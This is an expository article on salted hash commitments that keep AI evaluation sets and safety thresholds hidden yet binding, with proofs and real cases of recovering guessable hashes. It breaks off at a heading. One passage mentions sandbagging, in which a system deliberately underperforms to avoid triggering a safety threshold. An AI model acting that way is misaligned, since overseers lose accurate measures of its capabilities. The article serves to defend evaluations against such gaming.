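# Salted hash commitments to held-out AI evaluation sets and safety thresholds

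## What it means to commit to an evaluation before running it

A hash commitment lets someone fix a piece of information now, keep it secret, and prove later what it was. Cryptographers developed the idea in the early 1980s for problems such as tossing a coin fairly between two people who cannot see each other. In AI evaluation, the information is usually a set of test questions, their answers, or the score a model needs to pass. The evaluator makes the commitment, and may be a government institute, an auditing firm, an academic group, or sometimes the company that built the model.

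Suppose an evaluator is about to test a new model on a set of hacking tasks and decides that the developer should add safeguards if the model completes at least 20% of them. Before the model's release, the evaluator runs the line "threshold=20%" through SHA-256 and posts the result on its website. SHA-256 is a hash function, a fixed public procedure that turns any input, from one character to a whole dataset, into a string of 256 bits (usually written as 64 characters). The same input always gives the same output, but changing one character of the input changes the output completely. The posted string looks random to a visitor, and nobody knows how to work back from an output to its input.

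A visitor who suspects that the threshold is a whole percentage can hash all 101 lines from "threshold=0%" to "threshold=100%" and compare each result with the published hash. The twenty-first line, "threshold=20%", matches and reveals the threshold. Cryptographers call this a guessing attack, or brute force, and it works without reversing the hash function. Uncertainty about the exact wording helps the evaluator very little, because trying a thousand phrasings with each of the 101 numbers takes about a hundred thousand hashes, which a laptop can compute in a moment.

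The posted string is a *commitment*. The *opening* is the evaluator's later release of the original line, which others can hash and compare with the posted string. A commitment should be both *binding* and *hiding*, but the bare hash is only binding. Binding means that the evaluator cannot open the commitment to two different messages. To swap 20% for 25% after seeing the scores, the evaluator would need two lines with the same SHA-256 output, and nobody has found such a pair. Hiding means that outsiders can learn nothing useful about the message from the commitment before the opening.

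How badly hiding fails depends on how predictable the message is, which is usually measured by *min-entropy*. If the most likely value of the message has probability 1/2^h, the message has h bits of min-entropy. A threshold that is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 0 to 100 has log₂ 101 bits, or about 6.7. Real thresholds have less because people like round numbers. If an outsider assigns a probability of 1/4 to a threshold of 20%, the message has at most 2 bits of min-entropy for that outsider. The hash's 256-bit output does not increase the message's min-entropy.

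### Secret salts and public salts

The remedy is to hash something unguessable along with the message. Hallam-Baker (2018) set out the problem as a spy story in *Komitments*, a posting to a cryptography mailing list. Bob has found out that a colleague, Konrad, is an enemy agent. The police want him to keep quiet until they have made their arrests, and Bob wants to be able to show afterwards that he knew. A hash of "Konrad is an enemy agent" might give the secret away, because many of the sentence's characters are guessable. So he adds 128 random bits to the sentence before hashing, and keeps those bits to himself until he wants to make his claim. If the threshold example is treated the same way, an attacker has to guess the random bits as well, with 2^128 possibilities for each of the 101 lines. Cryptographers have proved that this hides the message, under certain assumptions about the hash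 function. If Bob loses the random bits, he can no longer prove his claim.

People call such a random string a salt. A commitment needs a *secret salt*, which the evaluator keeps private until the opening. The term can mislead because it comes from password storage, where the salt is not kept secret from someone who has the database. A website mixes a random string into each user's password before hashing it, and stores that string beside the hash. This gives two users with the same password different hashes, and it prevents an attacker from preparing one table of hashed passwords to use against every site. It does not protect any single password against guessing, because an attacker who has the database can read the salt and add it to each guess. Websites accept this because they need the salt to check logins, and a good password is hard to guess anyway. If an evaluator prints the salt next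 to the hash of a threshold, it gives almost no protection, because the outsider can add it to each of the 101 lines and finish just as quickly.

### Commit, evaluate, reveal

To commit, the evaluator puts the message in a file, generates a random salt, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. The evaluator keeps the file and the salt, while everyone else sees only the 64-character hash and the date it was published.

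Someone other than the researchers needs to record the date of a commitment. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists SHA-256 hashes for its 16 planning documents, but the times beside them come from the authors' own computer. A deposit made now cannot prove when a document was written, as the paper notes, and it offers the table "as a record, not as proof". *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of methods for spotting anomalies in graph data, registered hashes of its study files with OSF, a public registry for research plans, at four points between 13 and 16 October 2026. The first set fixed the plan before anyone had looked at the combined results for the newly added methods. OSF kept the entries under embargo until the paper appeared, so outsiders could not check guesses about the files against the hashes. The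 entries are now public, and a reader can hash the released plan and compare the result with the first entry. The timing of changes between the four points, and of the later follow-up work, rests on the authors' private records.

Running the test can reveal the questions to the developer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to send every question there. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point out that the developer could log each question and perhaps train on it later. After the run, the developer may have the questions and can certainly keep its own model's answers, but only the evaluator has the answer key, the threshold and the salt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, proposes that those companies promise not to view, retain or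 train on evaluation inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent, though a hash cannot enforce such a promise.

To reveal the commitment, the evaluator releases the file and the salt. Anyone can then hash them together and check that the result matches the string published at the start. Once the test set is public, however, it can end up in the next model's training data. An evaluator that wants to keep using the questions can avoid this by revealing only some of them, provided it committed to them in separate pieces.

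### Who would guess, and at what

The developer whose model is being tested has the strongest motive to uncover the threshold and answer key. Knowing the threshold would let it adjust the model until the score falls on the side it prefers, and knowing the key would let it train the model on the answers. It is also the best-informed potential attacker, since it may have seen the questions during testing. Rival developers may face the same test with their next model, so they would also want the key. The general public has less to gain, but a student who recovers the key for fun and posts it online does about as much damage as a cheating developer, because the post could end up in anyone's training data.

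How easily an outsider can guess the committed content depends on what the hash covers. A threshold is the easiest to guess because it is a single number, probably a round one. An answer key to public questions is much longer, but outsiders can read the questions and work out most of the answers, which leaves only the hard ones to guess. A test set whose questions are also secret is normally impossible to guess, because an outsider would have to reproduce pages of text exactly, including the spacing.

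Even when a test set is secret, an unsalted hash lets anyone who finds an apparent leaked copy check whether it is genuine by hashing it. This is known as a confirmation attack. A secret salt also prevents the attack, provided the salt has not leaked with the copy.

### Why evaluators want to hide things and still be held to them

Evaluators keep test material private mainly to prevent contamination, in which questions or answers leak into a model's training data and raise its score without improving its ability. Truong and colleagues describe an early example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none out of ten recent ones. Models can also find answers during the test. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote in late 2025 that its instructions for one set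 of hacking challenges had failed to tell models not to look up solutions online. It suggested that benchmark authors could share solution files only on request. Keeping test material private has since become common official advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists keeping questions or answers private as a way to reduce the risk. NIST's new testing programme, AITE, uses datasets that developers cannot see, according to the PYMNTS article *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026).

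Truong and colleagues argue that outsiders have little reason to trust a ranking when one organisation writes the hidden test, runs it and perhaps sells consulting to the companies it ranks. They propose hiding a benchmark's content (questions, labels, scoring thresholds) and publishing its design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. A commitment suits this approach because it addresses one particular suspicion, that the evaluator altered the hidden content after seeing who did well, without publishing the content early.

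The other worry is that an evaluator could choose the pass mark after seeing the score. If they see a score of 18% and then announce that the danger line was 20%, they may be honest, but nobody else can tell. Carro, Burnell and colleagues write in *PREP-Eval* (2026) that commercial developers have a strong incentive to report only the benchmarks on which their system does well, or to choose whichever metric makes it look best. The paper compares them to drug companies, which for years hid evidence that a medicine did not work or had side effects. Medicine responded by introducing preregistration, in which researchers file their methods and planned analysis with a registry before the trial begins, and psychology later adopted the practice.

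A preregistration can be public, in which case it needs no hash or salt. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) used a public preregistration to guard against p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it yields the result one wants. On 25 March 2026, its authors registered their datasets, 11 test configurations, thresholds and a rule for which future models would count. They then tested the six eligible models that came out afterwards. Nobody could have seen the results at the time of registration, because the models did not exist.

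Hiding a threshold makes sense if the party under test can steer its score around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of sandbagging, where a system deliberately underperforms to avoid triggering a safety threshold, and a known threshold makes this easier to do with precision. If nobody can steer the score, publishing the threshold is simpler and leaves less to go wrong. Answer keys are different because publishing one in advance ruins the test. In some fields, publishing one afterwards would also be a bad idea. The same paper notes that biosecurity questions and answers may themselves contain information that should not circulate.

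### Who has asked for criteria in advance

Several documents from 2026 call for evaluators to make certain decisions before a run, but they differ on which ones. In January NIST opened a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, for public comment. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says the draft contains voluntary practices that begin with defining objectives and choosing benchmarks. A funding proposal on the grants site Manifund reports that the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. The International Network's document, which builds on the draft, says that evaluators need to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything. Specifying a test's purpose does not commit evaluators to a pass mark.

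*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors preregister the questions, metrics and success criteria before results are known, so that the conclusions come from a real test and not from a story fitted to early findings. It also says that auditors should be free to change an audit's scope as they go, since important problems may only show up halfway through. These two demands are compatible only if the auditor keeps a record of what changed. PREP-Eval, a six-phase protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, includes such a record. According to its summary, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, the evaluator submits the plan to a time-stamped repository in step 3.2 and explains every deviation from it in the final report in step 6.4.

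Of these proposals, only *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) mentions hashes. It presents a standard record for evaluation results, designed after a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice. Under its checklist, evaluators register or commit to a protocol before running it and report which thresholds and decision rules they specified in advance. A later item, under transparency, covers whether the report notes any cryptographic commitment and gives "hashes of non-public preregistration" as an example, but the checklist does not mention salts.

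Practice lags far behind. Reuel and colleagues applied their record to 635 benchmarks and found that the field for a preregistration link was filled in for 0.0% of them. Some of those benchmarks may have a preregistration that nobody linked, because developers appear to fill in the field voluntarily and the software that gathers the other information probably doesn't collect it. Documentation was also thin in general. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information the record calls for.

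A smaller count supports this. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government scheme in which companies have their AI applications tested, asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. The Manifund proposal reviews all 29 case studies from the 2025 and 2026 rounds and reports that a reader could work out the rule for passing from three of them. One gave an explicit number. The proposal's author is raising money for PRML, a format for hashing evaluation criteria before a run, and so has an interest in the gap being wide, but has published the verdict on each document for others to check. The proposal also includes an assurance firm's objection that the firm's managed assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing starts. If that is common, many evaluators do choose their thresholds in advance, but outsiders lack a way to verify it.

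## What the proofs say about hashing with and without a salt

Cryptographers define hiding through a game. An attacker picks two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁. The evaluator tosses a fair coin to choose one of them, commits to it and shows the attacker the commitment c. The attacker then guesses which message c contains. Blind guessing wins half the time, so success is measured by the *advantage*, which is twice the probability of winning, minus one. It is 0 for a blind guesser and 1 for an attacker who is always right. A scheme is hiding if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible advantage.

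Letting the attacker choose the messages is realistic, because a developer who has narrowed a threshold down to 20% or 25% already knows the two candidates. A scheme that is secure for the worst possible pair of messages will protect any threshold or answer key, however predictable.

### A bare hash always loses

If c is a plain hash, the attacker computes H(m₀) and compares it with c. If they match, the attacker answers m₀, and otherwise m₁, which gives an advantage of 1. *Not concealing*, a page of 1996 lecture notes from Brown University, gives the smallest case, in which the secret is either 0 or 1 and the recipient finds it by computing f(0) and f(1). The attack relies only on H always giving the same output for the same input, so a longer or better-designed hash doesn't prevent it. Canetti's 1997 paper *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* makes the general point that for any deterministic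 function f, the value f(x) is itself information about x.

A hash can fail to hide its input even if it is one-way, the property people often cite in its defense. One-wayness means that it is hard to find an input that produces a given output when the input was drawn at random from an enormous set. It doesn't cover an input drawn from a short list, like the 101 possible thresholds. Even for random inputs the guarantee is weak, since a one-way function may reveal half the bits of its input, as Canetti notes. The online chapter *Commitment Schemes* shows the difference between being one-way and hiding the input with a Pedersen commitment to a number m, which has the form g^m·h^r, where g and h are public and r is random. Without the random part, the commitment is just g^m. Recovering a random m from g^m is still believed to be hard, but anyone can compute g^m for two candidates and see which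 one matches.

An unsalted hash protects a message that is hard to guess, such as a long secret test set. If the message has h bits of min-entropy and the hash behaves ideally, q guesses find it with probability at most q/2^h. This protection comes entirely from the message's unpredictability, so a safety threshold, which is easy to guess, gets almost none.

### Why a secret salt works

Now suppose the evaluator publishes c = H(r, m), where r is a secret salt of k bits, with all 2^k values equally likely. The proof treats H as a random oracle, which is like a public table that lists an independent, uniformly random output for every possible input. The attacker can learn an entry only by looking it up, and can make at most q look-ups.

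Until the attacker looks up an input that begins with r, only the evaluator has read the entry for (r, m₀) or (r, m₁). To the attacker, c is therefore a random string that is independent of the entries the attacker has read and has the same distribution whichever message was committed. The attacker has learned nothing about the coin toss, and nothing about r except that it is not one of the salts tried so far.

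The attacker can succeed only by guessing r. Suppose each look-up tries a new salt, since repeating one would waste a look-up. The chance that the first i−1 tries all miss is (2^k − i + 1)/2^k. Given that they missed, try i hits with probability 1/(2^k − i + 1). Multiplying these gives a probability of 1/2^k that the attacker first hits r on try i. This is the same for every i, so q look-ups hit r with total probability q/2^k.

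To finish the proof, count every hit as a win for the attacker. Without a hit the attacker is right half the time. Writing E for the event of a hit,

Pr[win] ≤ Pr[E] + ½(1 − Pr[E]) = ½ + ½·Pr[E] ≤ ½ + q/2^(k+1),

and the advantage is at most q/2^k. Purdue University's *Cryptography CS 555* uses the same idea, telling the attacker whenever a query contains the right salt, and settles for the slightly looser bound ½ + q/2^k on the probability of winning.

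This bound can't be improved by much, because a simple attack reaches it. The attacker hashes m₀ with q different salts, answers m₀ if one of the results equals c, and answers m₁ otherwise. The attacker's advantage is q/2^k, apart from the tiny chance of an accidental match. With a 128-bit salt and 2^80 hashes, that is 2^-48, or about one in 280 trillion. With an 8-bit salt, the attacker needs 256 hashes to be certain.

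The bound does not depend on the message's min-entropy. The same argument covers an outsider who tries to name the threshold instead of choosing between two candidates. Suppose the outsider gives 20% a probability of 1/4 and gives no other value a higher one. After seeing the commitment and computing q hashes, the outsider has at most a 1/4 + q/2^k chance of naming the threshold correctly. The salt must be long enough by itself, because someone who already suspects a particular message needs to try only the 2^n possible values of an n-bit salt. MIT's *Recitation 6* (2023) argues that an attacker has to search all 2^(2n) pairs of an n-bit message and an n-bit salt, but that holds only if the message is unpredictable.

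### Many commitments at once

An evaluator who wants to reveal questions a few at a time needs a separate commitment for each question, with its own salt. With N commitments, a look-up helps the attacker if it contains any of the N salts. This happens with probability at most N/2^k, so q look-ups give an advantage of about qN/2^k.

The factor N describes a real attack. If the commitments cover the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, an attacker can hash the answer "A" with a guessed salt and compare the result with all 1,000 published strings. If a quarter of the answers are A, each hash has about 250 chances to match. Since 1,000 is close to 2^10, a 128-bit salt gives roughly the protection that a 118-bit salt would give a single commitment.

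The evaluator can remove the factor by including the item number in the hash, publishing H(i, r, m) for item i with a fresh r each time. Each look-up then includes one item number and can only hit that item's salt. If the attacker makes q₁ look-ups on the first item, q₂ on the second and so on, the chance of hitting any salt is at most (q₁ + q₂ + ...)/2^k, which is q/2^k again. A smaller benefit is that two items with the same answer no longer get the same hash if they happen to draw the same salt. Evaluators who worry about attackers pooling work across organisations can also include the benchmark's name in the hash.

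### Why the salt does not weaken binding

A salted commitment is binding as long as collisions in the hash function are infeasible to find and the salt has a fixed length. Without a fixed length, the same bytes could be read as a different salt and message. Suppose an evaluator commits to "threshold=20%" with salt r and, after seeing the scores, wants to claim the threshold was 25%. They would need another salt, r′, that makes "threshold=25%" produce the published hash, and (r, 20%) and (r′, 25%) would then be a collision. The salt gives a dishonest evaluator no new power, because without one they could still vary the spacing or wording of the file.

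The work needed to find a collision depends on the length of the output. For a 256-bit hash with no special weakness, an evaluator who prepares both openings in advance needs about 2^128 hashes before some pair matches. A longer salt does not change this figure, but the salt's position can matter. Hash functions such as SHA-256 start from a fixed internal value and process the input block by block. Canetti warns against putting the random salt in that starting value instead of in the input, because a cheating evaluator could then choose starting values as well as messages, which makes a matching pair much easier to find.

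### What a public salt does

An attacker who can read the salt still wins the hiding game every time. A public salt helps only against hashes computed in advance or reused across targets, as in password storage.

Without salts, an attacker can reuse the same hashes across questions. If an evaluator separately hashes the answers to 1,000 four-choice questions without salts, there are only four different strings to hash, so an attacker can decode the whole answer key by computing four hashes. Using a different public salt for each question raises that number only to 4,000 at most.

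An attacker who prepares in advance can store far less than a full list of hashed guesses. *Fixing Cracks in the Concrete* (Dodis, Guo and Katz, 2017) describes Martin Hellman's method for finding a secret with M possible values. After one long preparation, the attacker stores about M^(2/3) entries and can then find a secret with about M^(2/3) hashes. For M = 2^40, roughly a trillion values, both numbers are near 100 million. Rainbow tables, which are widely used to crack passwords, are a later refinement of this method.

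Dodis and colleagues analysed how far a public salt blunts such methods. In their model an attacker with unlimited computing power first studies the whole random oracle and keeps S bits of notes. Only then does the attacker see a random public salt, one of K possible values, and the hash of a random secret, and may compute q more hashes. Up to logarithmic factors, the chance of recovering the secret is at most

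Sq/(KM) + q/M.

The proof uses a compression argument. If an attacker succeeded more often than the bound allows, one could use the attacker to encode the random oracle's table in fewer bits than a random table requires.

The first term measures how much the precomputed notes help the attacker, and it becomes negligible when K is large. The second term measures ordinary guessing, which K does not affect. For an n-bit secret, an n-bit public salt restores the n bits of security the secret would have without precomputation. A threshold has so few bits that even perfect protection against tables adds almost no security.

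*Random Oracles and Non-Uniformity* (Coretti, Dodis and colleagues, 2019, first presented in 2018) extended the result from particular uses of a hash, proving that putting a public salt in front of every input defeats an attacker's preparation in nearly all uses. If an attacker without notes succeeds with probability ε at some task, such as forging a signature, an attacker with notes succeeds with probability at most about 2ε + 2Sq/K. *Tight Characterizations for Preprocessing against Cryptographic Salting* (Dong, Liu and Wu, 2024) removed the factor q, leaving 2ε + 2S/K. For some tasks, such as finding collisions, this matches the obvious attack, in which the attacker stores solutions for about S salts and hopes that one of them is used.

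Preparation also matters a little for secret salts, because SHA-256 is fixed and an attacker can study it before the evaluator commits. The closest case Dodis and colleagues treat is distinguishing the hash of a secret random input from a random string. For a k-bit secret, an attacker with S bits of stored notes who computes q hashes has an advantage of at most roughly √(Sq/2^k) + q/2^k. Take a 128-bit salt, 2^50 bits of notes (about 140 terabytes) and 2^60 hashes. Without notes the advantage is at most 2^-68, but with them the bound rises to about 2^-9. The best attack they know of achieves only about 2^-39, and it assumes unlimited computing power during the preparation, so this is no practical threat. A 256-bit secret salt lowers the bound to about 2^-73. Hashing in a fresh public random string along with the secret salt would also help, because the attacker would have to spread the notes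 over every value the string might take.

### What the random-oracle proof assumes

SHA-256 is a short public program, and nobody has proved that it behaves like a table of random entries. Canetti objects that a proof about random oracles gives no concrete assurance about a real hash function, and that some natural protocols are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any deterministic function in its place. Coretti and colleagues accept that such counterexamples exist but consider the known ones artificial. For ordinary uses, they regard the random-oracle bound as a good estimate of what the best possible hash function would achieve, once the model allows for preparation by the attacker. They also found that the estimate can be inaccurate for hash functions built from repeated blocks, as SHA-256 is. If such a function has a 256-bit output and takes a random salt as its starting value,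 a program exists that finds collisions with a size of about 2^85, including stored notes, whereas one would expect finding them to take 2^128 hashes. Preparing the notes would itself take an enormous computation. Dodis, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *How to Simulate Random Oracles with Auxiliary Input*, likewise call the plain random-oracle model overly optimistic about attackers with stored advice.

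Collision resistance alone does not guarantee that a salted hash hides the message. Suppose a collision-resistant hash is changed so that it also outputs the first bit of the message. Finding collisions is as hard as before, but commitments to two messages with different first bits are now easy to tell apart, with or without a salt. For this reason, *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* (Halevi and Micali, 1996) lists the hash of a message followed by a random string as a "false solution".

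Their objection is that collision resistance does not imply hiding, not that SHA-256 is broken, and nobody has found such a flaw in it. The salted commitment also needs much less than a full random oracle. It is enough that H(r, m), for a secret random r, looks random to anyone who does not know r. Cryptographers call a function with this property pseudorandom, and they already rely on hash functions for it when they authenticate messages. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes AI-assisted cryptanalysis from July 2026, mainly of the signature scheme HAWK and a version of the AES cipher cut from ten rounds to seven. It reports no attack on SHA-256.

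### Canetti's hash functions that hide all partial information

Canetti wanted to do without the random oracle. In his example, Alice prints a puzzle in a newspaper with a short string that lets readers check their solutions. The string should reveal nothing to readers who haven't solved the puzzle. Ideally, it would help them no more than an editor who answers "right" or "wrong" to each guess over the telephone. A commitment wouldn't work because Alice doesn't want to have to open it later.

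Canetti's solution is a randomised hash with a public salt. Let p be a large prime for which (p−1)/2 is also prime, and let h be an ordinary collision-resistant hash. To hash a message m, Alice picks a random square r modulo p and publishes r and r^h(m) modulo p. A reader with a candidate solution raises r to the power of the candidate's hash, modulo p, and checks whether the result matches Alice's second number. For example, with p = 23, r = 2 and h(m) = 5, she publishes 2 and 9, because 2^5 = 32 leaves the remainder 9 when divided by 23. Canetti proved that the pair reveals nothing beyond what the telephone editor would. His proof relies on a strengthened form of the Diffie-Hellman assumption, a standard conjecture about how hard it is to work with such powers.

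The guarantee requires that no single message be too probable. As Canetti notes, if the message is 0 or 1, anyone can run the check on both. His scheme would therefore suit a long, hard-to-guess answer that strangers should be able to check for themselves, but it would not protect a threshold. He also suggests using it to sign a document, such as IBM's quarterly earnings, before publication. An evaluator should be wary of that use, because if the document consisted of one headline figure, someone could find it by guessing.

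Canetti also proposes more efficient versions built from a standard hash. The simplest is to publish r and h(r, m). These versions need a new assumption, that the hash hides partial information when used in exactly this way. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it is a definite statement about a real function, so researchers can try to refute it.

### Hiding from an attacker with unlimited computing power

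Halevi and Micali's commitment scheme hides any message, even one that is easy to guess, from an attacker with unlimited computing power. It assumes only that the hash is collision-resistant.

The evaluator hashes the message to get a 256-bit string s, draws a secret random string x of 1,540 bits and computes y = H(x). The evaluator then picks a random table of zeros and ones, A, which turns any 1,540-bit string into a 256-bit string by bit arithmetic, applies it to x, and combines the result with s by exclusive or (adding bit by bit without carrying) to get b. The commitment consists of y, A and b. To open it, the evaluator releases the message and x, and anyone can redo the steps to check the commitment.

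The scheme hides s because Ax acts as a one-time pad on it. Even an attacker who could invert the hash would learn at most 256 bits of information about x from y. That leaves well over a thousand bits of uncertainty, which a random A condenses into 256 bits that are almost perfectly uniform, so b looks the same whatever s is. Halevi and Micali prove that the distributions of commitments to any two messages differ by less than 2^-k, where k is the length of the hash, here 256 bits. To cheat, an evaluator would need a second x or a second message with the same hash, and either would be a collision. However, the commitment takes up about 290 bytes instead of 32.

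A commitment c = H(r, m) with a short salt r isn't guaranteed to hide the threshold m from an attacker with unlimited computing power. With 101 thresholds and a 128-bit salt, there are about 2^135 possible inputs and 2^256 possible outputs. Almost certainly only one of those inputs produces c, and the attacker would find it by trying them all. The hiding is only *computational*, meaning that it relies on the search taking too long to carry out. A 256-bit salt doesn't change this, because each wrong threshold has about a 37% chance of having no salt that produces c, and the attacker could rule those thresholds out. With a 512-bit salt, every threshold would match c for about 2^256 different salts, and even unlimited computing power would give an advantage of only around 2^-128, if SHA-256 behaved like a random oracle.

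No commitment scheme can guarantee both binding and hiding against parties with unlimited computing power. If the evaluator could never open c in two ways, only one message would fit it, and an outsider with unlimited computing power could find that message by exhaustive search, as MIT explains. Which guarantee should be stronger depends on how long each has to last. Binding has to hold only until the commitment is opened, while hiding has to hold for as long as the content is sensitive, which may be decades for biosecurity questions. This favours schemes like Halevi and Micali's for material that an evaluator never means to release. For a threshold that will be public within a year, computational hiding is enough.

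### Quantum search and the choice between 128 and 256 bits

A quantum computer could find a salt faster than by trying values one by one. Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, finds one item among 2^k in about 2^(k/2) steps. Here each step would be a quantum evaluation of SHA-256. Finding a 128-bit salt would take about 2^64 steps, and a 256-bit salt about 2^128. If the attacker also didn't know which of 101 thresholds was committed, the search would take only about ten times as long.

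The 2^64 steps of a quantum search have to run one after another, so at a million steps a second they would take about 580,000 years. A million machines working in parallel would speed up the search only a thousandfold. A 128-bit salt is therefore sufficient against any currently foreseeable attacker, quantum or otherwise.

A 256-bit salt is still the better default. The extra 16 bytes go in a file the evaluator has to keep anyway. They restore the full margin against quantum search, make up for the factor of N lost if someone leaves out the item numbers, and cover the theoretical gap left by an attacker's notes.

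A longer salt does not strengthen binding. The best known quantum method for finding collisions in a 256-bit hash takes about 2^85 steps, however long the salt. Dong and colleagues proved that for an ideal hash no method can do substantially better, even if the attacker prepares in advance, as long as a large enough public salt is chosen after that preparation. An evaluator who wanted a wider margin against collisions would need a hash with a longer output, such as SHA-512.

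## How quickly guessable benchmarks and thresholds can be recovered from a hash

The proofs measure an attack by the number of hashes the attacker computes. The time this takes depends on the attacker's hardware, and the number of hashes needed depends on how well the attacker can guess. The best measurements of both come from outside AI, where companies and public bodies have often relied on bare hashes to hide personal data and researchers have often recovered it.

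### Taxi licences, phone numbers and other short lists

In 2014, after a freedom-of-information request, New York City's taxi regulator released records of more than 173 million trips. It had replaced each driver's licence number and each cab's medallion number with an MD5 hash. A newer hash function, such as SHA-256, would not have helped. Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, looked at the code for one driver who seemed to be doing an incredible amount of business and realised that it was the MD5 hash of the character "0". The entry was a data error, but it showed him how the regulator had made the other codes.

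Licence and medallion numbers follow fixed patterns. Pandurangan counted about 3 million possible licences and 19 million possible medallions, and hashed all 22 million in under two minutes. Using about ten rented computers, he then replaced every hash in the dataset with the original number in less than an hour. Public lists connect those numbers to drivers' names. Attackers can test guesses the same way when an evaluator hashes answers one at a time, because one easy question is enough to confirm how the evaluator formatted the rest.

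In a similar case, some shops track customers by the MAC address, a permanent identifier that a phone transmits when it looks for a network. The tracking firms hash the address before storing it. Web Policy's *Questionable Crypto in Retail Analytics* (2014) describes a test in which a cracking program running on a graphics card recovered the address of the author's own phone from its hash in 12 minutes, for 65 cents.

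Many messaging apps upload hashes of a user's contacts' phone numbers to find out which contacts have an account, supposedly so that the company cannot read the numbers. In *All the Numbers are US* (2021), Hagen, Weinert and colleagues measured how well this protects the numbers. Official numbering plans allow about 52 trillion phone numbers worldwide. The researchers kept only the mobile numbers, then dropped those that Google's number-checking software or WhatsApp's registration system rejected, which left 118 billion candidates.

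They first searched this list with two data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). At the GPUs' rated speed, the search should have taken less than 13 seconds, but it took 15.3 hours because the cracking program spent most of its time distributing work in small batches. For the extended version, *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* (2022), the group used a different program on a single consumer GPU. It searched all 118 billion numbers in 37 to 65 seconds with SHA-1, the function that the messenger Signal had used. With SHA-256 it took 134 to 302 seconds, depending on how many hashes it was looking for at once. An inefficient program can therefore take thousands of times longer than an estimate based on a GPU's rated speed.

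Hagen and colleagues also built a rainbow table, a precomputed attack that a public salt prevents. The table took up 30.4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and they used it to recover more than 99.99% of numbers in under 50 milliseconds each.

Email and IP addresses have the same weakness. In *Hashing of personally identifiable information is not sufficient*, Marx, Zimmer and colleagues (2018) argue that the limited range of such data makes an attack faster than a search through every possible input, and they support this with a study of breaking such hashes. Technologists at the US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2012 that a program could find the Social Security number behind a hash in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. In *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), FTC staff updated the estimate to a matter of seconds. It can take even less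 time, since there are only a billion possible numbers and one current GPU can try them all in a twentieth of a second. The staff told companies not to claim that hashing makes personal data anonymous, but added that hash functions have valid uses in security.

### What a public salt did for internet domain names

None of those hashes had a salt. The Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, provides a large test of public salts. An extension called DNSSEC signs the directory's answers so that nobody can forge them. When someone asks for a name that doesn't exist, the server proves its absence by returning a signed record of the existing names just before and after it in alphabetical order. Anyone can therefore copy the directory by asking for one missing name after another. The operator of .uk called this "a show-stopper", and the operator of .de thought it conflicted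 with German data protection law (both quoted in Wander, Schwittmann and colleagues, 2014, *GPU-based NSEC3 Hash Breaking*).

Engineers designed NSEC3 to meet such objections. This type of record contains hashes of the neighbouring names instead of the names. An operator could add the same salt to every name in its part of the directory. The salt had to be public, because whoever checks an answer needs it to recompute the hash.

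Wander and colleagues collected 345,000 hashes of .com domain names in about half a day and attacked them with graphics cards. They tried all short names by brute force. For longer names, they inserted common strings of letters into 7.1 million names from public lists, and used the names they had already found to train a simple model of which letters tend to follow which. They recovered 64% of the names in four and a half days. The .com hashes had no salt, so we can't tell from this result whether a salt would have helped.

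A later survey, Wander's *Measurement Survey of Server-Side DNSSEC Adoption* (2017), gathered 5.7 million hashed names from almost every top-level domain (an ending such as .com or .nl). There are about 3.6 trillion possible names of up to eight characters, few enough to search completely, but far too many longer names to try them all. Seven graphics cards, the oldest from 2011, recovered 78.9% of the names in about two weeks. The 2014 study had listed salts for .nl and .eu and none for .com and .net, but the salts made no visible difference in 2017, when Wander recovered 78% of the names under .nl and 91% under .eu, against 75% for .com and 88% for .net.

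The quality of the guesses made a large difference. Wander found only 39% of the names under .jp and 8% under a Korean-script domain, presumably because the word lists suited those languages poorly. Repeating the hash, which some operators did to slow attackers down, had little effect. The .la domain repeated it 150 times, and Wander still recovered 96% of its names. In *Taking the DNS for a Walk; NSEC3 Prevalence and Recoverability*, Mitchell later recovered 44% of the names in the 20,000 most popular NSEC3-protected zones, the separately run parts of the directory.

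NSEC3 allows a salt, but Hardaker and Dukhovni's later *Guidance for NSEC3 Parameter Settings* advises operators not to use one. A salt normally stops an attacker from preparing one table for many targets, but NSEC3 already hashes each name together with its domain, so "www" has a different hash under each domain. Adding a salt that stays the same does not make the hashes harder to crack. A salt would help only if the operator changed it while the attacker was still collecting hashes. Wander found that the Belarusian domain .by changed its salt every ten minutes, too fast for a crawler that sent one query at a time. Hardaker and Dukhovni consider this impractical for most operators because each change requires rebuilding and signing the whole chain of hashes.

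An evaluator cannot use even that trick, because anyone can copy a commitment as soon as it is posted. A public salt is also redundant, as it was in NSEC3, if the hash already includes the benchmark's name and the question's number. In a comment on the FTC's 2012 post, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky said that trying every possible Social Security number against a hash with a known salt is a small amount of work.

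### Thresholds

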